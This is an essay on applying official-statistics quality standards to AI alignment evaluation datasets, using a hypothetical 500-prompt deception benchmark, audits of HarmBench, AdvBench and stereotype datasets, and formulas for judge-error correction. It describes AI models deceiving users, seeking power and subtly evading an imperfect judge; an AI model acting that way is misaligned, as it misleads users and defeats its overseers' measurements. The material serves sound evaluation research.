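# Quality Assurance Standards for Datasets Used to Evaluate AI Alignment

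## What do statisticians mean by quality, and what is an alignment evaluation dataset?

An alignment evaluation dataset is a set of prompts, questions or scenarios, called items, that researchers use to test whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, for example honestly and without causing harm. Some items have an answer key, as in a multiple-choice exam. Others require free-text answers, so the author writes a rubric for deciding which answers are good or bad. The grader may be a person, a short program that compares answers with the key, or a judge model (an AI model that grades another system's answers). A scoring rule then turns the grades into a score, usually a percentage. AI researchers call the dataset and its scoring rule together a benchmark.

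Official statistics are figures that government agencies produce on prices, jobs, population and similar matters. The agencies have spent decades working out how to judge whether a figure is good enough to use, and they publish codes, handbooks and indicators on the subject. No organization appears to have adopted their framework for alignment evaluation datasets. But people also rely on published alignment scores that they didn't produce themselves, so it is worth asking how much of the framework applies to these datasets and which of their known failures it would catch.

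### A made-up dataset of 500 prompts

Suppose a researcher writes 500 prompts to test whether a model deceives its users, using 50 templates with 10 variants each. In one template, the model works as a sales assistant for a used-car dealer. The prompt contains an instruction from the dealer to close the sale and an inspection report that mentions a fault. A customer then asks whether anything is wrong with the car. The variants change the car, the fault and the customer's wording. In other templates, the model has, say, missed a deadline or failed a software test, and someone asks how the work is going.

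A judge model reads each answer alongside the rubric. It marks an answer as deceptive if the answer would lead the user to believe something that the prompt shows to be false. If it marks 60 of the 500 answers, the score is 12%.

Anyone using that 12% figure faces several possible problems. The judge may be wrong about some of the answers. The fifty templates may not represent a wider range of prompts. A newer model may have seen the prompts in training. A second laboratory, with a different judge, may get 20% from the same model. These are different kinds of defect, and no single measure of quality would cover them all. Statisticians had much the same difficulty with their own figures.

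### From accuracy to fitness for purpose

Accuracy was the first part of quality that survey statisticians learned to measure well. Salgado and Oancea (2020), in *On new data sources for the production of official statistics*, trace the theory behind it from Kiær's "representative method" of 1895, through Bowley's and Neyman's work on probability sampling, to the US Census Bureau in the middle of the twentieth century. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far an estimate is likely to be from the true figure. Later work also covered errors that don't come from sampling, such as those caused by misunderstood questions. The glossary in the *European Statistical System (ESS) handbook for quality and metadata reports* (2020), from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, still has an entry for "error profile",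 with a reference to Brooks and Bailar (1978). An error profile is a thorough account of what statisticians know about each kind of error in a given survey, but it covers only accuracy.

A figure can be accurate and still be of little use. A perfect unemployment rate does not help a government much if it arrives three years late, or if nobody can find out whom it counts as unemployed. The idea that quality depends on use came partly from industry. The United Nations (2019), in its *National Quality Assurance Frameworks Manual for Official Statistics*, treats total quality management as the foundation of the general quality frameworks that later inspired the statistical ones. This is a style of management in which the whole organisation works towards products that satisfy customers at the right time and price. (W. Edwards Deming belongs to both histories. He helped to develop survey sampling,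 and he also made popular the "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle that managers use for continuous improvement.)

The International Organization for Standardization formally defines quality as the degree to which a thing's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. The United Nations defines it more simply as "fit for purpose". Users' needs define the requirements, and the agency has to balance those needs when they differ. According to the manual, agencies came to agree over the preceding 20 years that quality has several dimensions and that no single measure captures it.

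Whether the 500 prompts are good enough depends on what they are used for. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model overnight needs a quick, repeatable number, and can accept a judge that is too harsh as long as it is equally harsh on both. The same dataset may be unfit for a regulator who wants to know how often the model deceives real customers, because the regulator can't accept a judge that is too harsh.

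Defining quality this way is risky because almost any dataset fits some purpose, and an author under pressure can pick the purpose after seeing the data. The agencies guard against this through quality assurance: they fix standard criteria in advance and report on all of them, including those on which a statistic does badly. The UN Statistics Division's *Quality Management*, a chapter of a handbook for national offices, uses this term for the planned work that gives people confidence that a statistic will meet their needs. Quality assessment is the part of that work that checks how well the statistic meets them.

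### The European Statistics Code of Practice

The standard criteria in Europe come from the European Statistics Code of Practice, which dates from 2005 and was revised in 2011 and 2017. According to *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice*, from Luxembourg's statistical office, STATEC, the Code contains 16 principles and 84 indicators, and all statistical authorities in the European system commit to it. *The European Statistics Code of Practice*, from the French statistical office, Insee, describes it as a self-regulatory instrument, though a 2009 EU regulation puts the main quality criteria into law. A further revision is coming. Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), a news item on the Code's twentieth anniversary, reports that the director-general called for preparations to start and that a panel discussed how the Code might take account of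 artificial intelligence.

The principles fall into three groups. Seven concern the institution: professional independence, coordination, a legal mandate to collect data, adequate resources, commitment to quality, confidentiality and impartiality. Four concern the statistical process: sound methodology, appropriate procedures, a tolerable burden on survey respondents, and cost effectiveness. The other five concern the output, and these are what statisticians usually mean by quality dimensions.

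A code about the quality of numbers has more to do with institutions than with the numbers. The International Monetary Fund, which has its own quality framework, explains that users often cannot replicate or verify the data, so they have to trust the people who produce them. An outsider can at least rerun a public set of prompts on a public model. If the dataset is secret or the developer has not released the model, the outsider has to trust whoever produced the results, as someone reading a census table does.

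The table's definitions of the five output principles follow the 2009 regulation and Eurostat. The last column applies each principle to the 500 prompts by analogy, since the European documents do not mention AI test datasets.

| Output principle | Meaning in official statistics | The same question for the 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How far statistics meet the current and potential needs of users | Do the prompts cover the kinds of deception that users of the score care about? |
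| Accuracy and reliability | How close estimates come to the unknown true values, and how little the first published figures change later | How far is 12% from the true rate of deception, and would correcting the dataset move it? |
| Timeliness and punctuality | The gap between an event and the figures on it, and the delay after the promised release date | Does the score describe the models that people use now? |
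| Coherence and comparability | How safely users can combine figures, or compare them across places, fields and times | If two models score 12% and 20%, is the difference in the models or in the way two laboratories tested them? |
| Accessibility and clarity | How easily users can obtain the figures and understand them from the documentation | Can an outsider find out which judge model and which rubric produced the 12%? |

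Eurostat defines reliability in terms of data revision, so a statistic is reliable if later revisions change its first published value little, whereas psychologists and many AI researchers use the word for agreement between repeated measurements.

The dimensions also conflict with each other. If the researcher publishes all 500 prompts, outsiders can understand the score better, but the prompts are more likely to end up in the next model's training data. If the researcher replaces old prompts with new ones, the dataset stays current, but this year's scores are harder to compare with last year's. The United Nations warns of such trade-offs in general terms. Eurostat's glossary defines a "quality index" as a weighted mean of several indicators, but a single number would hide these trade-offs.

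The UN manual is mostly consistent with the European Code and has the same output dimensions. It has 19 principles instead of 16, on four levels instead of three. The extra level covers the management of a country's statistical system as a whole, while the European Code has one principle on coordination, grouped with its institutional principles. The manual is guidance, and each country may adopt it, adapt it or keep its existing framework. It also covers at some length data from companies and other producers outside government. In that respect it is the closer model for AI evaluation, where laboratories, universities and non-profit groups all write datasets and no central office coordinates them.

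### From principle to indicator to quality report

A principle such as "statistics should be timely" can't be checked as stated, so European statisticians make it checkable in steps. They use the word "indicator" for two different things in the process. The 84 indicators in the Code are statements of good practice that an office can point to when it has to show that it complies. Eurostat's 16 standard quality and performance indicators are measurements. Three of them cover timeliness and punctuality: the time lag to the first results, the time lag to the final results, and the delay against the announced date.

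The offices then put these measurements, with explanations, into reports that follow one template of 19 concepts and 80 sub-concepts. The producer version has all 16 measurements and 72 of the sub-concepts, and statisticians use it to find and fix problems. The user version has eight measurements and 56 sub-concepts, and helps outsiders decide whether the figures suit their purpose. The two versions share 48 sub-concepts, so staff write that text once. Eurostat sometimes reserves the name "quality report" for the producer version. In the wider sense, a quality report is any published document that describes how a statistic was made and how it performs on each quality dimension. EU law requires member states to send the Commission reports on the quality of their data, and requires Eurostat to assess that quality and publish reports on it.

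The same chain could apply to the 500 prompts, though again only by analogy. The principle is accuracy. The statement of good practice might be that the researcher checks a random sample of the judge's grades against those of careful human graders. The measurement is the share of grades on which the judge and the human graders disagree. The quality report gives that share with the sample size, the judge's version and the date.

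Of the 16 measurements, seven concern accuracy and revisions, three timeliness and punctuality, three accessibility and clarity, and two coherence and comparability. Only one concerns relevance, the rate of data completeness, which is roughly the share of the required figures that the office supplies. A deception dataset could score perfectly on that measure, with all 500 prompts present and graded, even if most of the prompts tested reading comprehension instead of deception. So the agencies have the most measurements where sampling theory and record-keeping support them, and very few for whether a statistic measures the right thing. That question is probably the hardest one for alignment datasets, and the framework should not be expected to settle it with a formula.

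In official statistics, unlike in AI, a "benchmark" is usually a more reliable figure, often an annual total, to which statisticians adjust weaker but more frequent estimates. Eurostat defines benchmarking a little more broadly, as comparison against a recognised standard, and gives the example of quarterly and annual estimates of value added from different sources. Once the annual figure exists, statisticians can see how the quarterly estimates relate to it, and they carry that relationship forward to improve the estimates for the latest quarters. AI researchers seldom have such a figure. Nobody has a trusted figure for how often a model deceives people, so the researcher cannot adjust the 12% to match it.

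### An earlier transfer, to algorithms

The agencies have already extended their framework once to cover machine learning. In 2019 the High-Level Group for the Modernisation of Official Statistics, an international body of statistical offices, started a machine learning project that produced, among other things, the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022), who present it, explain that existing frameworks were designed for traditional methods and mostly addressed final statistics. Offices were interested in using machine learning for the intermediate steps. A typical example is a program that assigns occupation codes to survey answers in which people describe their work. Nobody publishes the individual codes, but the published employment figures depend on them. The new framework therefore complements the older ones, and Yung and colleagues recommend using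 them together.

*Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) lists the framework's five dimensions as accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness. Accuracy and timeliness are also among the European Code's output principles, and cost effectiveness is among its process principles. Explainability (whether people can understand why the algorithm gives its result) and reproducibility (whether the same data and code give the same result) address a worry about "black boxes". The list omits relevance and comparability, which makes sense because they are qualities of the final statistic.

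A judge model is much like the program that assigns occupation codes. It reads free text and attaches a label, and the published score depends on 500 such labels. Yung and colleagues do not discuss this, but it would be natural to apply the algorithm framework to the judge and the output principles of the Code to the 12% score. For the judge, accuracy is agreement with careful human graders. Reproducibility is a practical problem because a judge may label the same answer differently on different days, and the company that runs it may withdraw that version. Cost effectiveness is usually the reason for using a judge model.

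Schenk and Kern (2024) have since extended the framework. In *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, they argue that fairness should be a dimension of its own, and they explicitly address the data as well as the algorithm. Tam applies the framework to a case further from its original use, in which an AI assistant helps to develop a new statistical method, and concludes that the five dimensions "travel well". Accuracy and reproducibility match Tam's own checklist directly, while explainability and cost effectiveness match it only loosely. Tam helped to write the original framework, so this evidence is not independent, but it does show that the dimensions can be useful outside their original setting.

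### Writing items is not sampling

Statistical agencies and people who build alignment datasets differ most in where they get their material. An agency measuring the employment rate starts with a target population, such as all adults living in a country in a given month. It obtains a list that covers most of them and draws people from it with known probabilities. People who build alignment datasets usually write the items themselves or have a model generate them. There is no list of all the situations in which a model might deceive someone, so no situation has a known chance of selection.

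Salgado and Oancea argue that survey data have two advantages over data that a business or a government department happens to collect. Statisticians define every variable strictly before they collect anything, and survey methodology then connects the data to a target population. The 500 prompts have the first advantage, because the researcher decides what counts as deception and writes prompts to fit, much as a survey designer writes a questionnaire. They lack the second because they were not sampled from a target population. Salgado and Oancea quote Hansen and colleagues, who in 1983 defended probability sampling because it avoids inferences that rest on "judgments of the analysts conducting the survey". The choice of 50 templates is a judgement of this kind.

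Ordinary machine learning has a partial answer, but it isn't available here either. According to Schenk and Kern, practitioners train a model on one part of their data and measure its errors on the rest, which gives a valid estimate of how the model will do on new data. This works as long as the new data resemble the old. Because the split is random, the test part at least represents the collection it came from, whereas prompts written by hand do not represent any larger collection.

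Unlike the author, a statistician with a real population can test a method against a known answer. Tam tested a new sampling method on an extract from the 2021 Australian Census, treating it as a small population with a known employment rate. For each of 50 trial samples, the method gave an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time. In New South Wales it did so only 70% of the time. Tam traced the fault to a regression that applied one national pattern to every state, and gave each state its own term. The figure rose to 98% on the same samples but only to 86% on 50 new ones. Tam considers the 86% consistent with a true figure of 95%, but Tam's own margin of error, 73% to 94%, just excludes 95%, which suggests that the repair was incomplete. These checks were possible only because the true rate for the extract was known. No such extract exists for deception, so there is no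 way to test by trial whether an interval around the 12% contains the true rate.

Defining the true rate also requires first choosing a population. Eurostat distinguishes the target population from the "ideal population", the set of units to which a particular user would like the figures to refer. Different users have different ideal populations, and the producer has to balance these against each other and against what is feasible. A hospital considering the model cares about conversations with patients, and a bank about conversations with borrowers. Whoever wrote the 500 prompts could name a target population, perhaps "English-language conversations in which a business has a reason to mislead a customer". That would tell readers more than "tests deception" does, but it would not provide a list of conversations to sample from.

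The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Statistical agencies do not always have probability samples, and Eurostat's handbook treats non-probability surveys as a separate type that needs its own way of reporting accuracy. Price statisticians in many countries use judgement to choose which products to follow, although they take the weights from surveys of what households buy. An AI developer that keeps logs of real conversations can list those from last month and sample from them at random. However, few outside researchers have such logs, and the most worrying kinds of deception may be too rare to turn up in a sample of any reasonable size.

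The researcher can apply much of the framework without defining a population of situations. This includes dating the prompts, documenting the rubric, recording corrections and measuring the judge's errors on these 500 answers. But accuracy in the full legal sense, closeness to an unknown true value, requires a population. Without one, the 12% describes only one model on these prompts with this judge, and anyone who applies it to real customers is trusting the researcher's view that the 50 templates resemble the conversations that matter.

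## How many items are wrong, duplicated or out of scope?

Even without a population to sample from, someone can read each of the 500 prompts and check whether it tests deception, whether it duplicates another prompt, and whether the rubric would mark an honest answer as a lie. Statistical offices do similar checks on the lists from which they draw their samples, and they have a standard indicator for entries that don't belong on the list.

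### Items that do not belong

Eurostat's *ESS Guidelines for the Implementation of the ESS Quality and Performance Indicators* (2014) define the over-coverage rate as the share of units on a list that fall outside the target population, such as dead people in a population register or closed firms in a business register. Eurostat does not apply the rate to AI tests, but a dataset can be treated as the list, and an item as out of scope if it does not test the stated behaviour. For example, one variant of the used-car prompt might contain an inspection report with no fault in it. There is then no fault to conceal, so the model's answer is no evidence about deception.

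Without the weights that statisticians attach to sampled units, the formula is:

over-coverage rate = (O + (1 − α) × Q) / (O + E + Q)

O is the number of items out of scope, E the number in scope, and Q the number that reviewers can't decide on. α is the estimated share of undecided items that are in scope. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of the 500 prompts out of scope, 400 in scope and 60 undecided. The out-of-scope rate is 8% if all the undecided prompts are in scope (α = 1) and 20% if none are (α = 0).

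Eurostat's rule is to set α to 1 unless there is strong evidence against it, which gives the lower figure. That is reasonable for a business register, where a phone call may settle whether a firm still trades. But doubts about whether a prompt tests deception often come from uncertainty about what deception means, which a factual check can't resolve. For alignment datasets, it would be better to publish both figures.

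The rate also depends on what the author says the target is. HarmBench is a widely used set of 400 requests for harmful content. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) breaks down the 398 that remain usable in one public set of results: 199 are direct requests, 99 put the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. If the target is everything that developers don't want a model to produce, the copyright items belong. If the target is help with hurting people, they don't, and the over-coverage rate is at least 25%. (A model can also pass a copyright item simply because it never memorised the text.)

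Some items in AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, are doubtful because developers could disagree about whether a model should refuse them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point to its questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They find the same problem in tests of over-refusal, which check that a model answers prompts that look dangerous but are meant to be harmless. One such prompt asks for an email that resembles a phishing attempt so that the user can learn the warning signs, but a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse it. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful. This would leave fewer disputed items, but the dataset would cover only harms that developers largely agree on.

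None of Eurostat's 16 indicators measures under-coverage, the share of the target population that is missing from the list. Reviewers who count the bad items in a dataset can't tell how many good ones are missing. A set of ten flawless prompts would have an over-coverage rate of zero but would still be a very poor test of deception.

### Copies and stock phrases

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) looked for near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench. It scored the similarity of every pair of prompts within each dataset and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench is duplicated. At 0.99, where the prompts are almost exact copies, the share is more than 11%.

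They ran the same check on equal-sized samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K tests capability, so it serves only as a comparison. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench prompts are unique, against nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench has much less duplication, with 16% of prompts duplicated at that threshold, against 3.5% of problems in its GSM8K sample.

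The duplicated share of AdvBench ranges from 11% to 89%, depending on the similarity threshold, and Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that no threshold is generally accepted. The lower thresholds probably overstate duplication, because two prompts that both ask for a step-by-step tutorial will look alike even if one is about burglary and the other about malware. Shared wording of this kind is less likely to explain the duplicates counted at 0.95 and 0.99.

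A duplicate gives one request extra weight, though it doesn't make any single result wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of alignment failures on 24 benchmarks, includes an extreme case. The 60 items in one benchmark, on racial bias in stories, were 12 pairs of stories repeated five times each. A model that goes wrong on one pair therefore loses five items, and its score is less certain than a score from 60 distinct items would be.

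Eurostat says the over-coverage rate may capture duplicates. That suits accidental copies, but some repetition is deliberate. The researcher included ten variants of each template in the 500 prompts to test whether the customer's wording affects the model's honesty. This is fine if the researcher says which prompts share a template and reports results by template as well as by prompt.

A single item can also contain duplicates. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which built a test of whether models give in to pressure from users, found that some of TruthfulQA's wrong options had the same meaning under different letters. A model that switches between such options appears to have changed its answer, even though the meaning is the same. The paper replaced 10 questions and chose new wrong answers for another 7.

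Golchin and Wetter also object to the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, where "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" are among the most frequent phrases. They argue that real attackers hide their purpose and rarely write like this. When they reworded the requests to remove such cues, models complied far more often. But they don't show how many items contain such phrases, and their picture of real attackers comes from earlier literature, not a log of attacks. Loaded wording puts an item out of scope if the dataset's stated target is skilled attackers, but not if it is people who ask bluntly for terrible things.

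### What the audits found

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), one of the oldest audits and the one with the clearest design, examined four datasets that test language systems for stereotyping. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs consist of sentence pairs, one more stereotypical than the other, and the score is how often a model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a system links "he" or "she" to an occupation according to gender stereotypes. Four of the researchers read items from all the datasets and agreed on a list of faults, then checked random samples of 100 tests for them, or all 120 templates in the case of Winogender. Because the samples were random, the shares of tests with faults are estimates for the whole datasets, which most audits can't provide.

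| Dataset | Pairs in dataset | No fault found | No fault, or only basic ones such as typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within one sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, across two sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

Spelling errors explain little of this, since ignoring them raises the share of CrowS-Pairs items without faults only from 3% to 7%. Many of the faults are about scope. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American horse. The paper takes its title from a StereoSet item that is labeled "race" but tests no obvious racial stereotype. Its first sentence is about liking Norwegian salmon (misspelled), and the next is about an exchange student who is good at either art or football.

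*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) compared its own dataset with StereoSet by asking crowd workers to judge samples from both. They approved 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the one-sentence items in StereoSet, and the paper concluded that CrowS-Pairs was substantially more reliable. A year later, the researchers with the list of faults passed only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 6% of the StereoSet items, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of 100. Because the pass rate depends so much on who checks the items and what they look for, an error rate means little unless the auditor has published a definition of an error.

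People still use these datasets, though not always as released. Before drawing any conclusions from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned both along the lines Blodgett and colleagues had proposed.

An answer key can be wrong for an entire topic. In 2022 Anthropic published a dataset of 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as whether a model seeks power or wealth. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. The model under test answers with a letter, and the key gives the letter that shows the tendency being tested. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a critique from a 2024 training programme for alignment researchers, reports several defects in the machine-written part. Some questions appeared ten or more times, some records had answers but no question, and a few options contained hints,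 including one that ended "(DON'T PICK THIS)". The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely reversed.

The critique reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the machine-written ones, and cites this as evidence that two sets with the same name can give opposite results. But an inverted answer key may explain much of the gap. If the critique scored the machine-written questions with the faulty key, the true figure is 12% rather than 88%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13.

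The critique also describes limit testing, an easy check that would expose an inverted key. The tester tells a model to give the most power-seeking answers it can, and then the least. The score should go to 100% and then to 0% on sound questions, but to 0% and then to 100% if the key is inverted.

The position of the answers can distort results in a similar way. In *Just Ask Jev*, the small model Llama-3.2-3B picked option B on at least 75% of the items in a group of benchmarks. It appeared to misbehave 71–76% of the time when the bad answer was B and 16–26% when the bad answer was A. Putting the bad answer first in half of the items would stop position from raising or lowering the average, but the result would still be very weak evidence of this model's character.

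More recent audits use AI systems to read far more items than people could. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports that its automatic auditor found major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate was 42.2% for tasks on safety and alignment, the highest of any field, and 13.2% for mathematics. The researchers attribute such differences to complicated test environments and grading rules, which leave more room for unstated assumptions. That is plausible, but an automatic auditor may also object to a vague rubric more readily than to a mathematics problem.

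*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows that the number of label errors found depends heavily on the auditor. It examines the test portion of HH-RLHF, in which people compared two answers and marked the more helpful or less harmful one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed suspect labels and confirmed 191 errors. When the researchers gave the same cases to two other models, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong. The 38 are probably the most reliable, though the three AI models may share preferences that the human raters did not have.

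Some of the faults are clear. In JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model resists attempts to talk it out of its rules, the detector in *Just Ask Jev* seemed to raise four false alarms about refusals among the harmless requests. Three of the four answers were plain refusals mislabeled "no refusal". Across all 24 benchmarks, the researchers read 311 items and found faulty or debatable labels or scoring in 135. This is not the benchmarks' error rate, because a review that starts from cases where a detector and a label disagree will find more faults than a review of a random sample. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives another example, from a test called RM-Bench, which asks "Why can brown rice not speak correct English?" The answer marked as correct invents a slang meaning for "brown rice", and the answer marked as wrong points out that the question makes no sense.

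ATBench is a set of records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe, with further labels for the kind of risk, failure and harm. According to *ATBench* (2026), five graduate students from the team that built the dataset read every record after automatic filtering and before release. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 records but made 165 corrections to the finer labels, spread over 129 records. Users can therefore rely on the verdicts more than on the finer labels. Reviewers from outside the team might have changed more.

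### Finding suspect items from the pattern of answers

Reading every item takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones to check first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from school exam design. If the best pupils tend to get a question wrong and the worst get it right, the question is probably faulty. The paper applies the same check to benchmark items, with AI models in place of pupils.

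1. Collect the results of many models on every item, and put them in a grid with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Assume that a model's average score captures everything the test measures about it. This amounts to assuming a single underlying trait. The chance that model i gets item j right is then σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's level of the trait, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Exam designers know this as the Rasch model.
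3. Work out what that implies. A model with more of the trait is more likely to be right on every item, so any two items should tend to go right or wrong together. No pair should have a negative correlation.
4. For each item, compute the average correlation with all the others. (Truong and colleagues use the "tetrachoric" correlation, which is designed for yes-or-no data.) Sort the items with the lowest average first.
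5. Give the top 50 to an expert, who decides which are really faulty.

They tried this method on nine benchmarks, most of them capability tests. On the benchmark where it worked best, the expert confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%). Because these were the most suspicious items, the 84% measures how efficiently the method uses an expert's time, not how much of the test is faulty. In GSM8K, an earlier review had found 88 invalid questions out of 997, and the method led to another 16.

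One of the nine was a safety test, AIR-Bench, with 5,693 items based on government regulations and company policies. Some of its prompts are in heavy dialect. One asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. The item is supposed to test whether the model perpetuates a negative stereotype, but models that took "bird" literally scored better. On another item, any answer that mentioned consulting a professional passed.

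The method has some weaknesses that matter more for alignment than for arithmetic. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organisations, but they had 41 models for AIR-Bench. The assumption that a dataset measures a single trait is also less likely to hold. If a dataset mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that it should answer, a model that refuses everything gets all the harmful requests right and all the harmless ones wrong. An over-eager model does the reverse. The two groups will then correlate negatively, and the method may flag good items. Truong and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that this can happen when a test measures several things. The method also cannot detect a fault that all the items share. For example, inverting the whole answer key leaves the correlation between every pair of items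 unchanged.

They also used an AI model, OpenAI's o1, to review the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer keys and some sample answers. About 30 of the results were invalid, and 98% of the results o1 flagged as invalid really were. Only about two of the 30 had a faulty question or answer key. In the rest, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because it was written as $7.00 instead of $7.

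### When the grader makes mistakes

Grading mistakes do the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model really deceives the user in 2% of its answers. The judge model catches 90% of the deceptive answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of the honest ones (its specificity). That sounds like a good judge. For 10,000 answers, the result is:

| | Judge marks as deceptive | Judge marks as honest | Total |
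|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest answers | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The observed rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.74%, more than twice the true rate. Of the 474 flagged answers, 294 (62%) are false alarms, because 98% of all answers are honest and the judge wrongly flags 3% of those.

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can undo the distortion. The observed rate equals true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity), and solving for the true rate gives:

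true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.0174 / 0.87 = 2%, as it should. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. With the same judge, the 12% from the 500 prompts would become 10.3%, and about 13 of the 60 flagged answers would be false alarms. So the correction matters less when the behaviour is common.

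Real rates of harmful answers are often closer to 2% than to 12%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 1,535 harmful answers among 41,944 prompt-answer pairs from seven models, or 3.7%. More than half of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but the models mostly answered them safely. If the grading had the error rates in the example, the true figure would be about 0.8%, and most of the answers counted as harmful would be safe. Those error rates are invented, and the researchers did compare their judge with two human annotators on 1,050 pairs. But a rate of 3.7% is hard to interpret unless the judge's specificity is reported with it.

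The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the judge's two error rates are known. An observed rate of 4.74% corresponds to a true rate of 0.9% if the judge's specificity is 96%, but 3.1% if it is 98%. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point would require careful human grades for roughly 1,100 honest answers, more than twice as many as the whole dataset contains. If the observed rate is below 3%, the formula gives a negative rate of deception, a sign that the assumed specificity is too low or that the result is due partly to chance.

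The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on those used to check it. Suppose the researcher measured the judge's 90% detection rate on an older model that lied clumsily. A newer model lies just as often but more subtly, and the judge catches only 60% of its lies. The observed rate falls to 4.1% and the corrected rate to 1.3%, so the newer model looks more honest because its lies are harder to detect. This is the formula's most worrying failure for an alignment dataset. Researchers can address it by checking the judge again, by hand, on answers from each new model.

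The same arithmetic applies to automatic auditors of datasets. If the auditor that found major issues in 42.2% of safety tasks and 13.2% of mathematics tasks had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% (also invented figures), the corrected rates would be 40% and 4%. The safety rate would barely change, but most of the mathematics tasks it flagged would be false positives.

### Is disagreement between raters an error?

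This arithmetic assumes that each answer has a true label. People don't agree on a label for some items, and researchers disagree about how to interpret that. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) heard from some benchmark developers who treated low agreement as a bug and others who treated it as a feature. They also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels. The makers often set a minimum level of agreement and dropped items below it.

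Treating disagreement as error is reasonable when the cause is confusion. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), automatic judges rated answers from 26 small language models as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The ambiguous answers were concentrated among harder prompts and, especially, poor-quality or barely intelligible text. The judges mostly disagreed about whether to use the ambiguous category, and seldom did one call an answer safe when the other called it unsafe. That looks more like difficulty in reading the answers than a clash of values. But the result is weaker evidence about people, because these judges were AI models, which have no religion or nationality and may have learned much the same norms.

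The opposing argument is based on items such as AdvBench's questions about drugs. Two raters may both understand the prompt and the answer perfectly and still give different grades because the drug is legal in one rater's country but not in the other's. More training would not make them agree unless it involved telling one to adopt the other's rules. In line with this argument, Google's DICES dataset (2023) has many raters from different backgrounds judge the safety of each conversation and keeps their separate ratings.

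The two views lead to different standards. If disagreement is error, the standard should require trained raters, at least two grades per answer, a minimum level of agreement, and a rule for settling or dropping the remaining cases. However, if the researcher removes 100 of the 500 prompts because raters disagreed about them, the score covers only deception that everyone recognises, and may miss a used-car salesman's half-truths. If disagreement is information, the standard should require a record of who the raters were and how their grades were distributed, so that the data distinguish an answer that six out of ten raters call deceptive from one that all ten do. For contested answers, the judge has no sensitivity or specificity in the ordinary sense, only a rate of agreement with a particular group of people.

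A researcher can find out which kind of disagreement a dataset has by giving the same raters the same answers a few weeks later. If individual raters change their minds, much of the disagreement is noise. If they stick to their grades and still differ from each other, the disagreement is probably about the rubric or about values, and rewriting the rubric will show how much of it was about the rubric. Both tests need the individual grades, but many datasets keep only the majority verdict, from which those grades can't be recovered. A standard could require authors to keep each rater's grade and still be neutral in the dispute, because anyone can compute the majority verdict from the individual grades.

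## How uncertain is a score computed from the dataset?

The 12% would be uncertain even if the researcher had removed every faulty prompt and the judge made no mistakes. A colleague writing the same test would have thought of different prompts, and the model would have failed a different share of them. Statisticians call this sampling error, and it arises whenever they observe only part of a population. All other error is non-sampling error, which can come from a list that leaves people out, respondents who refuse to answer, or clerks who enter the wrong code.

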